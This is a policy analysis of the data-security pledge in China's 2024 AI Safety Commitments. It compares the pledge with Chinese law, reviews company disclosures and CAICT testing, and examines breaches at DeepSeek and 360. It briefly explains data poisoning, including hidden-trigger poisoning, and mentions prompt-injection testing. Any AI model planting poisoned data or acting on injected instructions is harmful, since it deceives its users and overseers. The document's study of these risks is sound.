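# The data-security promise in China's 2024 AI Safety Commitments and how far its signatories have kept it

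## What the companies promised about data, and what Chinese law already required

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) are a voluntary pledge in which Chinese technology companies set out how they will develop and run AI systems safely. Seventeen companies endorsed it on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The pledge has six parts, on safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research. Commitment III, on data security, covers both training data, which developers use to build a model or tune it further, and operational data, which a company handles while its service runs, such as chats, uploaded files, logs and business secrets.

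Most of Commitment III was already law in China when the companies signed it, so its value depends on the few places where it goes further than the law and on whether anyone checks that the companies comply.

### Who wrote the pledge and who signed it

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, issued the Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted them, according to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. CAICT also runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general.

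The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents at Georgetown University, gives the signatories' legal names, and two of them can mislead. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. (AGORA also dates the document to 1 December, probably a placeholder for the month.) Under their usual names, the first signatories were:

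- the large technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance
- the language-model start-ups 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI
- the older AI companies 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- the security company 360
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

The first list of signatories includes most of the leading Chinese developers, but not Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories.

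The signatories call the text their "code of conduct" and declare themselves "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but no clause specifies an inspector, a complaints channel, a deadline or a penalty. *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of 2024, describes the timelines for carrying out the pledge as undefined. CAICT did ask signatories to send details of their implementation by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and their evaluation datasets. Concordia AI took this request as a sign of serious intent, though the pledge sets no penalty for ignoring it.

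Article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires industry associations to write codes of conduct on data security and to guide their members in following them. The Commitments are the kind of self-regulation the state had asked for, so it is less surprising that they follow the statutes so closely.

### The duties in Commitment III

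Commitment III is four sentences long in English. An outsider who wants to test it can split it into six duties:

1. Write data-protection policies.
2. Detect data poisoning and deal with it promptly.
3. Keep training data accurate and reliable.
4. Encrypt operational data.
5. Limit access to operational data to authorised use.
6. Stop models from giving out protected data without authorisation.

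Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in training data so that the model learns from it. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to make it fail only when a particular trigger appears, which is much harder to notice. The duty on model output covers a kind of leak that ordinary databases do not have. A model that has learned from confidential files, or that can search them while answering, may reproduce their contents for someone who isn't allowed to see them, even without a break-in.

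CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, published a later and longer version of the pledge in both Chinese and English, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The Chinese wording is narrower in places. Where the English has "encrypt operational data", the Chinese has 加密存储, "encrypted storage". On that reading, the promise covers data stored on a server but not data travelling between a user's phone and that server. The English commits companies to "ensuring" the accuracy of training data, while the Chinese verb, 把控, is closer to "keeping under control". The English "unauthorised" output is 非法输出, "unlawful output", in the Chinese, so the law determines which output is prohibited.

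Commitment III names the two kinds of data to be protected but doesn't mention stages of a system's life. The words "life cycle" appear in Commitment I, which is about risk management in general. Summaries of the pledge can also give the mistaken impression that companies promised to protect data throughout a system's life.

### What the law already required

Five instruments matter here, and all of them applied within days of the signing.

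The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the broadest of these laws. It defines data as any record of information, so it covers business secrets and training sets as well as personal details. Under Article 27, anyone who processes data must run a security management system "throughout the whole process", train staff and take technical measures. Article 21 requires data to be ranked by the harm that a leak or alteration would do, with stricter protection for data the state lists as important or core.

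The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) dates from 2016; the article numbers here follow the amended text. It applies to every network owner, manager and service provider, including all the signatories. Article 23 requires them to prevent unauthorised access, leaks, theft and tampering, using measures that include encryption, and to keep network logs for at least six months. Article 44 forbids them to disclose personal information without consent.

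The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is more specific about personal data. Article 51 lists internal rules, encryption, de-identification and limits on what each employee may do with the data.

Generative AI has its own regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Generative AI Measures. Under Article 7, developers must use lawful sources and take effective steps to make training data more truthful and accurate. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the personal information its service handles. Article 11 protects users' inputs and usage records. A provider may not unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user or pass them to others.

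The Network Data Security Management Regulations took effect on 1 January 2025, eight days after the signing. Article 19 requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security management of training data and to prevent and handle risks to it.

| Duty in Commitment III | Binding rule | How well the rule covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Written data-protection policies | Data Security Law, Art. 27; Cybersecurity Law, Art. 23; Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 51 | Fully |
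| Detecting and handling data poisoning | Network Data Regulations, Art. 19; Cybersecurity Law, Art. 23 (tampering) | In general terms; none of these articles names poisoning |
| Accurate and reliable training data | Generative AI Measures, Art. 7 | Yes, as a duty to take effective steps |
| Encryption of operational data | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 23; Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 51 | Yes, though the company has some choice of measures |
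| Access for authorised use only | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 23; Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 51; Generative AI Measures, Art. 11 | Fully |
| No unauthorised output by the model | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 44; Generative AI Measures, Arts. 9 and 11 | Well for personal information; for business secrets mainly through the general duty in Data Security Law, Art. 27 |

A signatory that left a database of user chats open to anyone would therefore break its promise and at least two statutes. But a company could comply with the letter of every statute in the table and still have no tool for finding poisoned data.

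The law also covers what a company must do when something goes wrong, which Commitment III does not address. Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, a company must fix a security flaw as soon as it finds one, and after an incident it must notify users and report to the authorities. Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law extends the duty to cases where a leak of personal information "may have occurred", so a company must notify and report even without proof of a leak. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the notice to include the kinds of data, the cause and the possible harm, among other things. However, a company whose measures effectively avert the harm need not tell the individuals unless the regulator orders it to. None of these provisions requires a company to publish its report to the authorities, so the lack of a public announcement does not show that the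 company reported nothing.

The Data Security Law's fines are small for companies of this size. For a breach of Article 27 or 29, Article 45 requires the regulator to order corrections and issue a warning, and allows it to add a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000. If the company refuses to make corrections, or causes serious consequences "such as a massive data breach", the fine is RMB 500,000 to 2 million (about $290,000), and the managers responsible pay RMB 50,000 to 200,000 each. The regulator can then also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which would be a much greater threat to Alibaba or Tencent than the fine. Only the Personal Information Protection Law sets fines that are large for such companies, up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover in grave cases.

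The Generative AI Measures have no fines of their own. The draft included them, but the drafters removed them from the final Article 21, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out. Regulators instead apply the penalties in the statutes. Where the statutes have no relevant provision, regulators first order the provider to correct the violation and can suspend the service if the provider refuses.

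Regulators have more power before a service launches. Article 17 of the Measures requires services able to influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and a filing. Concordia AI likens the process to licensing, because regulators get access to the model before its release and both the provincial and the national authority must approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had gone through the process. But the tests focus on what a model will say, so a model can pass even if the company stores its users' chats carelessly.

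### What has tightened since the signing

The most relevant addition is a national standard on training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), numbered GB/T 45652-2025. The regulator published it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies as a statute does, but it includes a procedure that a company or an outside assessor can use to check whether the company conforms.

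The standard distinguishes between 应 (shall) and 宜 (should), which matters for Commitment III. A company shall have a written policy that includes incident response, back up its training data, encrypt it in transit, label each batch so that its contents remain traceable, and assess the data's authenticity. Detecting and filtering poisoned data is only a "should" and is optional in the assessment procedure, so a company can pass without checking for poisoning.

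The pledge is therefore stricter than the standard on this one point, even though several signatories helped draft the standard. They include Alibaba, Baidu, 01.AI, iFlytek, Ant Group and China Mobile, and sister companies of other signatories, such as Huawei Cloud, also took part. The signatories had promised in December to detect poisoning, but the standard left detection optional in April. There may be a good reason, since poisoning is difficult to detect reliably in a very large dataset and a standard has to suit small developers too. The difference still suggests caution about how firmly the signatories meant the promise.

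Elsewhere the standard is more exact than the pledge. An assessor must confirm that a company protects its training data with measures such as identity checks, access control and encryption, whereas Commitment III mentions encryption and access control only for operational data. A company that trains on material from its users must have a record of their authorisation. Chinese assessors judge whether training data is "reliable" largely by whether it is free of forbidden content, rather than by its accuracy. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. When reviewers check a random sample of at least 4,000 training items by hand, at least 96% must be free of the risks listed in GB/T 45654-2025, a companion standard on the security of generative AI services.

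Rules on incident reporting have also become more precise. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, require ordinary network operators to report a serious incident within four hours. The older statutes said only "promptly" or "in a timely manner". In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released guidelines on emergency response for AI services. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) reports that the guidelines treat leaks, tampering and poisoning as data security incidents and place a mass leak of sensitive personal data in the second-highest of four grades.

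The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 on AI, which attracted the most attention, states that the state will support research, build training-data resources, improve ethical norms and strengthen security supervision. Concordia AI finds no new binding obligation for developers in it. The changes to the fines matter more. Under the old text, an ordinary network operator that failed to protect its network faced a fine of at most RMB 100,000. Article 61 now sets fines of RMB 500,000 to 2 million for severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, and up to RMB 10 million for exceptionally severe ones.

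### The comparison with Seoul

The Commitments have an international counterpart, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Singer (2025) compares the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. He finds them so similar, in places word for word, that he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He also finds that the Chinese pledge has more comprehensive security requirements for data and infrastructure. The Seoul text concentrates on red lines, meaning dangerous capabilities at which a company would have to act, and the Chinese pledge has none.

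This seems right as a comparison of documents. It is weaker evidence of how well either group protects its users, because companies in both groups have data-protection duties that a safety pledge doesn't need to repeat. For example, a Seoul signatory with customers in Europe must secure their personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, regardless of what it promised in Seoul.

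Singer also argues that the Chinese pledge carries more weight than its voluntary status suggests. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the AIIA, so companies have reason to read the pledge as a statement of what the government wants. As a precedent, he cites the recommendations and industry pledge that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced in 2019 and 2020, which later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

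Rules followed the earlier pledges on algorithms and deepfakes, but that precedent fits Commitment III less well than it fits the rest of the document. The data-security statutes were already at least three years old when the companies signed, and the 2025 training-data standard, which came afterwards, is less strict on data poisoning than the pledge. The ministry's backing may well make companies answer CAICT's letters, but it has not so far turned the new parts of Commitment III into law.

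### What the promise adds and what it leaves out

The pledge goes beyond existing law in three ways. First, it requires signatories to look for poisoned data, which is at most a recommendation elsewhere. Second, it specifically covers leaks of secrets through model output, which the statutes address only in general language, and it extends this protection to business secrets and the document collections that customers upload. Third, it applies more widely than the Generative AI Measures, which under their Article 2 cover only services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to that public. Commitment III has no such limit, so it also covers a model that a signatory sells only to banks or only abroad.

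Commitment IV includes an incident response mechanism for infrastructure, with clear responsibilities and improvements after an incident, but signatories did not promise to tell users about a leak. Commitment III does not limit how long a company keeps chats or specify the country where it stores them. It also does not settle whether a company may train its next model on those chats, because access must be for "authorized use" and a company can write that authorisation into its own terms of service.

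The promise also leaves out state access. Article 35 of the Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when police or state security organs need data for national security or a criminal investigation, and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law adds a duty of technical support. Officials must first complete "strict approval formalities", but neither article gives the user a right to know. Since such access is lawful, it presumably counts as authorised, so a signatory that handed over a user's chats in this way would still be keeping its promise. A company that refuses faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000. The range is the same for a first failure to protect data, but the regulator can choose whether to fine that failure and must fine a refusal.

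## What the companies and their alliance report having done

The companies and CAICT have published evidence that data-protection policies exist, but little that would let an outsider check whether those policies work.

### The July 2025 disclosures

In July 2025, seven months after the first signatures, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the Commitments. CAICT's January 2026 report gives that figure and counts 43 "typical practices" among the disclosures, covering all six commitments, from safety teams to frontier research. CAICT does not break the 43 down by commitment or company, so it is unclear how many concern data security. Its examples are the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, emergency response and red-teaming methods, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. None of these is specifically a data-protection measure, though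 they are only examples.

CAICT and the AIIA put the practices on a new website, which Concordia AI examined soon after its launch. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which covers the World AI Conference held in Shanghai that month, describes the entries as brief summaries of common practices that are "relatively generic" and give no detailed insight into what individual companies do. Neither CAICT nor Concordia AI reports what DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Zhipu disclosed under Commitment III.

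The site also listed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. If all 18 disclosing companies were signatories, at most four of the 22 disclosed nothing, and at least 13 of the original 17 took part. That is a good response to a request with no penalty for ignoring it, but CAICT does not state how much a company had to disclose to be counted.

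Elsewhere in its report, CAICT gives a few examples from named companies. Alibaba sets compliance requirements, including those for personal information, throughout a product's life. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security risks. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool that can check 30 AI components for vulnerabilities. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform, model interfaces and administration pages. It also runs penetration tests on them to find flaws such as interfaces that answer requests without authorisation. These tests are the most relevant to Commitment III, because the database that DeepSeek left open to the internet in January 2025 had a flaw of this kind.

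The reported measure closest to a defence against data poisoning is a method that Ant Group developed with Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University. It identifies polluted tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes) so that developers can remove violent, discriminatory or sensitive material. Detecting data poisoning is a different and probably harder task, because an attacker's planted examples may look harmless.

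CAICT gives no results for the companies' measures, such as how many flaws iFlytek found or how long it took to fix them. It also thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their guidance and support with the report, so the report is closer to the industry's account of itself than to an audit.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and other institutes released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, the updated version of the pledge. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged, so Commitment III has the same duties and gaps as before. The sixth now covers misuse of AI in high-risk settings, and a new seventh commits signatories to international cooperation.

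The Framework led to a dispute about DeepSeek. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that some key stakeholders, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader objected that there had been no second round to sign, because the Framework was a plan for the AIIA's future work. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they had implemented the original pledge.

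The companies' signatures seem to belong to the original Commitments rather than to CnAISDA's Framework. The Framework opens in the name of CnAISDA's member institutions and lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence from it is not evidence that DeepSeek withdrew. In the accompanying announcement, CAICT promised to work with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing. Six months later, CAICT still counted its 22 signatures under the original Commitments. "Work plan" is a poor description of the Framework, which consists of seven promises in much the same form as the original six.

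It is unclear whether DeepSeek disclosed anything. The reader cited CAICT's website as proof that it did, but CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies. DeepSeek could be a signatory that disclosed nothing, although the reader's specific claim makes this less likely.

### What DeepSeek has published itself

DeepSeek has also described its handling of data in two documents that it does not present as reports on the Commitments. They are *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, which explains how the company builds its models, and DeepSeek's (2026) privacy policy, last updated on 10 February. Together they address most of the duties in Commitment III, in general terms.

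| Duty in Commitment III | What DeepSeek states | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Written data-protection policies | It has a privacy policy and internal risk management systems | What the internal rules require |
| Detecting and handling data poisoning | Nothing specific | Whether it looks for poisoned data |
| Accurate and reliable training data | Filters remove spam, hate speech, pornography and possible infringements; algorithms and staff check for bias | How well the filters work, and whether anyone checks facts |
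| Encryption of operational data | It encrypts user input that it turns into training data | Whether it encrypts all stored chats |
| Access for authorised use only | It maintains "commercially reasonable" measures against unauthorised access | Which measures, and which staff can read chats |
| No unauthorised output by the model | It takes measures to keep personal information out of answers to other users | Which measures, and whether they cover business secrets |

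DeepSeek's statement on encryption is narrower than the promise. Commitment III covers operational data in general, but DeepSeek mentions encryption only for the user input that it reuses in training. The security section of its privacy policy does not mention encryption.

DeepSeek's two documents also differ on how much user data may go into training. According to the account of its training methods, DeepSeek's researchers produce the question-and-answer pairs for the later stage of training, with "a small portion potentially based on user input". DeepSeek says that it anonymises this portion and lets users opt out, but users cannot find out how large the portion is. The privacy policy's terms for European users are broader, and list user input, account data, device data and location among the data DeepSeek may use to train and improve its technology. DeepSeek keeps user input for as long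 as the user has an account, and stores it in China. The two documents are compatible, because the privacy policy sets out what DeepSeek may do, while the training account describes what DeepSeek says it does.

Such statements show that a company claims to have a policy, and regulators and users can hold the company to them, but they cannot show that the policy works. A company could publish every statement in the table without knowing that its database was unprotected.

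### Scoring what companies disclose

Outsiders can at least score such statements consistently. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Apple, on eight promises they had made to the US government. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and used as evidence only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each. The two agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

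The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this promise, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9% in one passage, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, and companies have good reason to keep some security details private. Still, at least one company met each indicator on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more. High scores need some caution too, because the researchers gave credit for a documented step even if the company acted against the same promise elsewhere.

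Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the lack of any mechanism to monitor the White House promises or report publicly on their implementation. They suggest that companies publish an externally verifiable report six months after making a pledge. The AIIA did better than the White House on reporting, since it collected and published disclosures within seven months, but the Chinese disclosures also fall short on verification. The same scoring method would suit Commitment III, whose six duties and 22 signatories make 132 yes-or-no questions. A public table with a source for each answer would be far more useful than 43 generic summaries.

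Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models has already scored DeepSeek in a similar way, though not against the Commitments. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek one point for describing how it processes training data and another for explaining why. DeepSeek scores zero on explaining how it implements those methods, identifying the main sources of user data in its training, and explaining how it notifies the users concerned.

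The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists a survey response from one signatory, Zhipu, but none from another, DeepSeek. The institute, a US non-profit, asked about AI safety in general, so Zhipu's reply is better evidence of its openness than of its data security.

### Testing by CAICT

In its January 2026 report, CAICT proposes future trials in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties to ensure that companies' disclosures are true and their measures effective. This implies that the 43 practices had not yet gone through such checks.

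CAICT already tests models with its AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched in 2024 and runs through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 methods of attack, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Data security was one of its three original areas, alongside legal red lines and social ethics. A revised framework in 2025 reorganised the tests under content, protection, application, scenario and frontier risks.

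Such tests work by giving a model prompts and judging its answers, so they can help show whether the model reveals protected data, the subject of the last duty in Commitment III. Checking whether a company encrypts its stored chats or restricts access to them would require inspecting the company's systems, which these tests don't do.

Results for individual companies are mostly not public. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, reviewed CAICT's earlier tests and found most of the results anonymised. For instance, CAICT reported that one type of attack had raised a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%, but did not name the model.

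CAICT was more open about a July 2025 test of 15 coding models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT builds its coding tests from fragments of real software and malicious instructions, so the ratings cover what a model will do with code, not how well the companies protect their users' data.

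For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new set of tests in June and July. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. Published results would be a clear improvement on anonymous ones, but registration is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away.

### New statements and a new pledge in 2026

Some signatories have begun to describe their safety work to investors. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* identifies the share-listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax as a new source on how Chinese developers present their safety work. These documents may deserve more weight than entries on a pledge website because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, although the companies wrote them for shareholders rather than users.

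The AIIA has also turned to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. After officials warned about the security of an agent called OpenClaw, the alliance began collecting best practices from cloud providers and running security tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

The China Internet Association, a different industry body, has also released a new pact meant to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed it. A Chinese industry digest, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), dates the signing to 9 July. The pact matters for Commitment III because an agent may need access to a user's messages, files and accounts, far more than people usually type into a chatbot. The four companies that TechNode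 names had all signed the Commitments in 2024. Neither report mentions inspections, penalties or any requirement that companies show how they kept their earlier promise.

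## What outside security researchers found, beginning with DeepSeek's open database

Outside researchers have documented a clear breach of Commitment III at DeepSeek, made public about five weeks after the signing, and a smaller lapse at the security company 360 in March 2026. Both concern the protection of data and keys. The evidence on data poisoning and on information leaked by models is less direct.

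### The open database

As DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Wiz, a New York cloud security firm, checked how well DeepSeek protected its internet-connected systems. Wiz mapped about 30 DeepSeek web addresses. Most hosted harmless things, such as the chatbot and technical documentation, but two led to a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz says it found the database "within minutes".

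The database held more than a million log entries, the oldest dated 6 January 2025, 13 days after the signing. They included, in plain text, users' chats, details of DeepSeek's internal systems and API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a service. Each entry is a line of a log, not a whole conversation, and InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* (2025) gives too high a figure when it reports "millions of lines of chat logs". A visitor also had full control of the database, which normally includes the power to change or delete records. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on its settings, but did not try.

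Wiz did not know whom to tell, so it sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Other accounts of the delay range from "less than an hour" to "within hours". Wiz published its findings on 29 January. A day earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had published Singer's comparison of the Chinese and Seoul pledges, which counted DeepSeek as part of a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards. DeepSeek may have agreed that safeguards were needed and still failed to apply a basic one.

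DeepSeek has not explained why the database was open. InfoQ, citing ClickHouse's chief executive, reports that the ClickHouse database software refuses outside connections by default, so someone had probably changed a setting. One social media user suggested that attackers changed it during a denial-of-service attack. This seems unlikely, because such an attack floods a service with traffic and does not by itself alter settings. DeepSeek did report "large-scale malicious attacks" in the week Wiz published its findings, but CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* dates the discovery to earlier in January.

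DeepSeek did not respond to questions from CyberScoop or from Communications of the ACM for its article *AI and Cybersecurity*. Neither outlet mentions a notice to users or any response from a Chinese regulator. DeepSeek may still have reported the incident to the authorities, since such reports need not be public.

Wiz sells cloud security and so had a commercial interest in a striking discovery about a famous company. Its main claims are credible all the same, because it described the contents of the database in detail and because DeepSeek took the database offline soon after the warning. But several things remain unknown:

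- **How long the database was open.** The date of the oldest entry shows when the records begin, not when outsiders could first reach them.
- **How many users it affected.** The prompts that Wiz looked at were in Chinese, though Wiz thought there could be others in more languages.
- **Whether anyone copied the data.** Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post that "we believe we're not the only ones who found it". He inferred this from how easy the database was to find, not from records of other visitors.

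Wiz listed what the database contained but ran no queries more intrusive than that. This was responsible, but it limited what Wiz could establish.

### How the case measures up against Commitment III

DeepSeek failed to limit access to authorised use, because the database had no access control. Under the China AI Industry Alliance text, such controls must protect business secrets, user privacy and databases that users upload. The chats fall under user privacy and DeepSeek's own keys under business secrets. Wiz did not report finding uploaded files.

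DeepSeek also failed on encryption, since Wiz could read chats and keys in plain text. DeepSeek may have encrypted the database's disks, but that would not have protected the data here. Disk encryption guards against theft of the hardware, while the database still decrypts its contents for anyone with access, and this one was open to everyone. Matt Guenther, of the security company Stratascale, told Communications of the ACM that the guidance on access control and encryption in ISO 27001, a common international security standard, would have prevented the fault. Commitment III asks for the same two measures.

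The case reveals little about the other four duties. DeepSeek may well have had written data-protection policies, but if so, they didn't work on this server. The leak came from a database rather than a model's answers, and Wiz found logs, not training data. An intruder might still have poisoned later training data by altering those logs, because DeepSeek states in an early user agreement that it collects and analyses users' inputs and the chatbot's outputs to improve the service. Nobody has reported that this happened.

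Commitment IV, on infrastructure, may be a better standard for judging the open database. In it, signatories promised to run regular penetration tests, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. An outside firm found the database in minutes using simple methods, so a regular test would very probably have found it too.

### What DeepSeek could say in its defence

The first log entry was dated less than two weeks after the promise was made. The promise had no deadline, and CAICT had given signatories until 15 March to report on their progress. But Chinese law had for years required companies to protect data such as user chats, so this timing is a poor excuse for leaving them exposed, though it would be a reasonable one for not yet having built a tool to detect poisoned data.

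DeepSeek's quick response counts in its favour. But Commitment III is a promise to protect data in the first place, and the public evidence suggests DeepSeek learned of the problem from outside researchers rather than its own monitoring.

A more legalistic defence is that the DeepSeek company that signed the commitments was not the one responsible for the database. The signatory is based in Beijing. In the early user agreement, from the chatbot's alpha test, DeepSeek named that company and a related one in Hangzhou as the parties to the contract with the user. But in the privacy policy of 14 February 2025, about two weeks after Wiz published its findings, DeepSeek named only Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the company in control of personal data, and it still did so in the February 2026 version. Wiz attributed the database to DeepSeek in general, so it is unclear which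 company ran it in January 2025.

The pledge would mean very little if a group could sign through one subsidiary and run its main product through another. It would therefore be a stretch to accept that the Beijing company's promise never covered the chatbot's users, though the company might argue this on formal grounds.

The early agreement also disclaims liability for leaks caused by "hacker attacks", though that term would not normally describe someone opening a database that had no password.

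### Tests of DeepSeek's app and login page

Two other security companies' findings on DeepSeek came out in the eight days after Wiz's.

NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and inspected its code and network traffic. The app sent some registration and device data, including the phone's language and operating system, over the internet without encryption. Apple's software normally blocks such traffic, but DeepSeek had turned this protection off for the whole app. In one place the app encrypted a user ID with 3DES, an outdated method, using a key written into its code, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone, though an attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone to do the same.

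These faults are real but narrower than NowSecure's summary suggests. The summary lists users' prompts among the data at risk, but in the detailed findings the unencrypted traffic consists of device and registration data. The app sends chats to addresses that all use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, so NowSecure did not show that chats were sent unencrypted. The unencrypted device data may not break the narrower Chinese wording of Commitment III, which covers only stored data.

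NowSecure also found that the app sends device data to Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business and also a signatory. The data can include the phone's name, which often contains the owner's name. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported NowSecure's warning that such details could identify a user when combined with internet addresses and data from advertising companies. But sending data to a cloud provider is ordinary practice, and Commitment III does not forbid it if the use is authorised.

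Tau (2025), in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, reports that Feroot, a Canadian security company, deciphered a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to identity-checking systems owned by China Mobile, another signatory. Two academic security experts, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary, checked the result for the Associated Press, and both confirmed that the code was there.

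Nobody saw the code send anything to China Mobile. The researchers tested logins only from North America, and Reardon thought the code probably runs for some users or some ways of logging in. Feroot's chief executive said it was "hard to believe" that the link was accidental. It may well have been deliberate, but a phone company's identity-checking system has an obvious use on a login page. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not comment. The finding shows a connection that DeepSeek should explain to its users, but it does not show unauthorised access to their data.

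### Why so much of the evidence concerns DeepSeek

All three examinations of DeepSeek became public between 29 January and 6 February 2025, just after its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. SecurityWeek noted that the company's popularity had attracted the security industry's attention. Such attention will make a company look worse than an equally careless one that nobody examines. NowSecure calls DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique" and notes that many apps collect similar device data.

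The open database is therefore strong evidence about DeepSeek's security in January 2025, but it only weakly suggests that DeepSeek was more careless than Alibaba or Tencent. The tests are also nearly two years old, and the app may have become better or worse since then.

Leaks from servers running DeepSeek's open models can also be mistaken for leaks by DeepSeek. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own server, which NowSecure recommends as a safer alternative to the app. If a business does this and leaves its server open, the business is responsible for the leak. DeepSeek has not broken Commitment III, because it never handled the data.

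### The leaked key at 360

In March 2026, 360 released Security Lobster, an AI assistant built on the OpenClaw agent. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, promised that the product would "never leak passwords", according to Neowin's *China's biggest cybersecurity firm accidentally leaked an SSL key*. But the installer, which anyone could download, contained a private key belonging to 360. The case is useful because 360 is a security company and had signed the commitments almost 15 months earlier, so it could not claim that the promise was new.

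A website uses such a key to prove its identity. Someone with a copy can set up a false server that a user's computer accepts as genuine and, if they can also redirect the user's traffic, read what the user sends. This key covered every address under the product's domain.

Early reports relied on screenshots. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) mathematically compared the exposed key with 360's public certificate. They matched, so the key was real. According to public records, 360 obtained a new certificate with a new key on 16 March, four days after the old certificate became valid.

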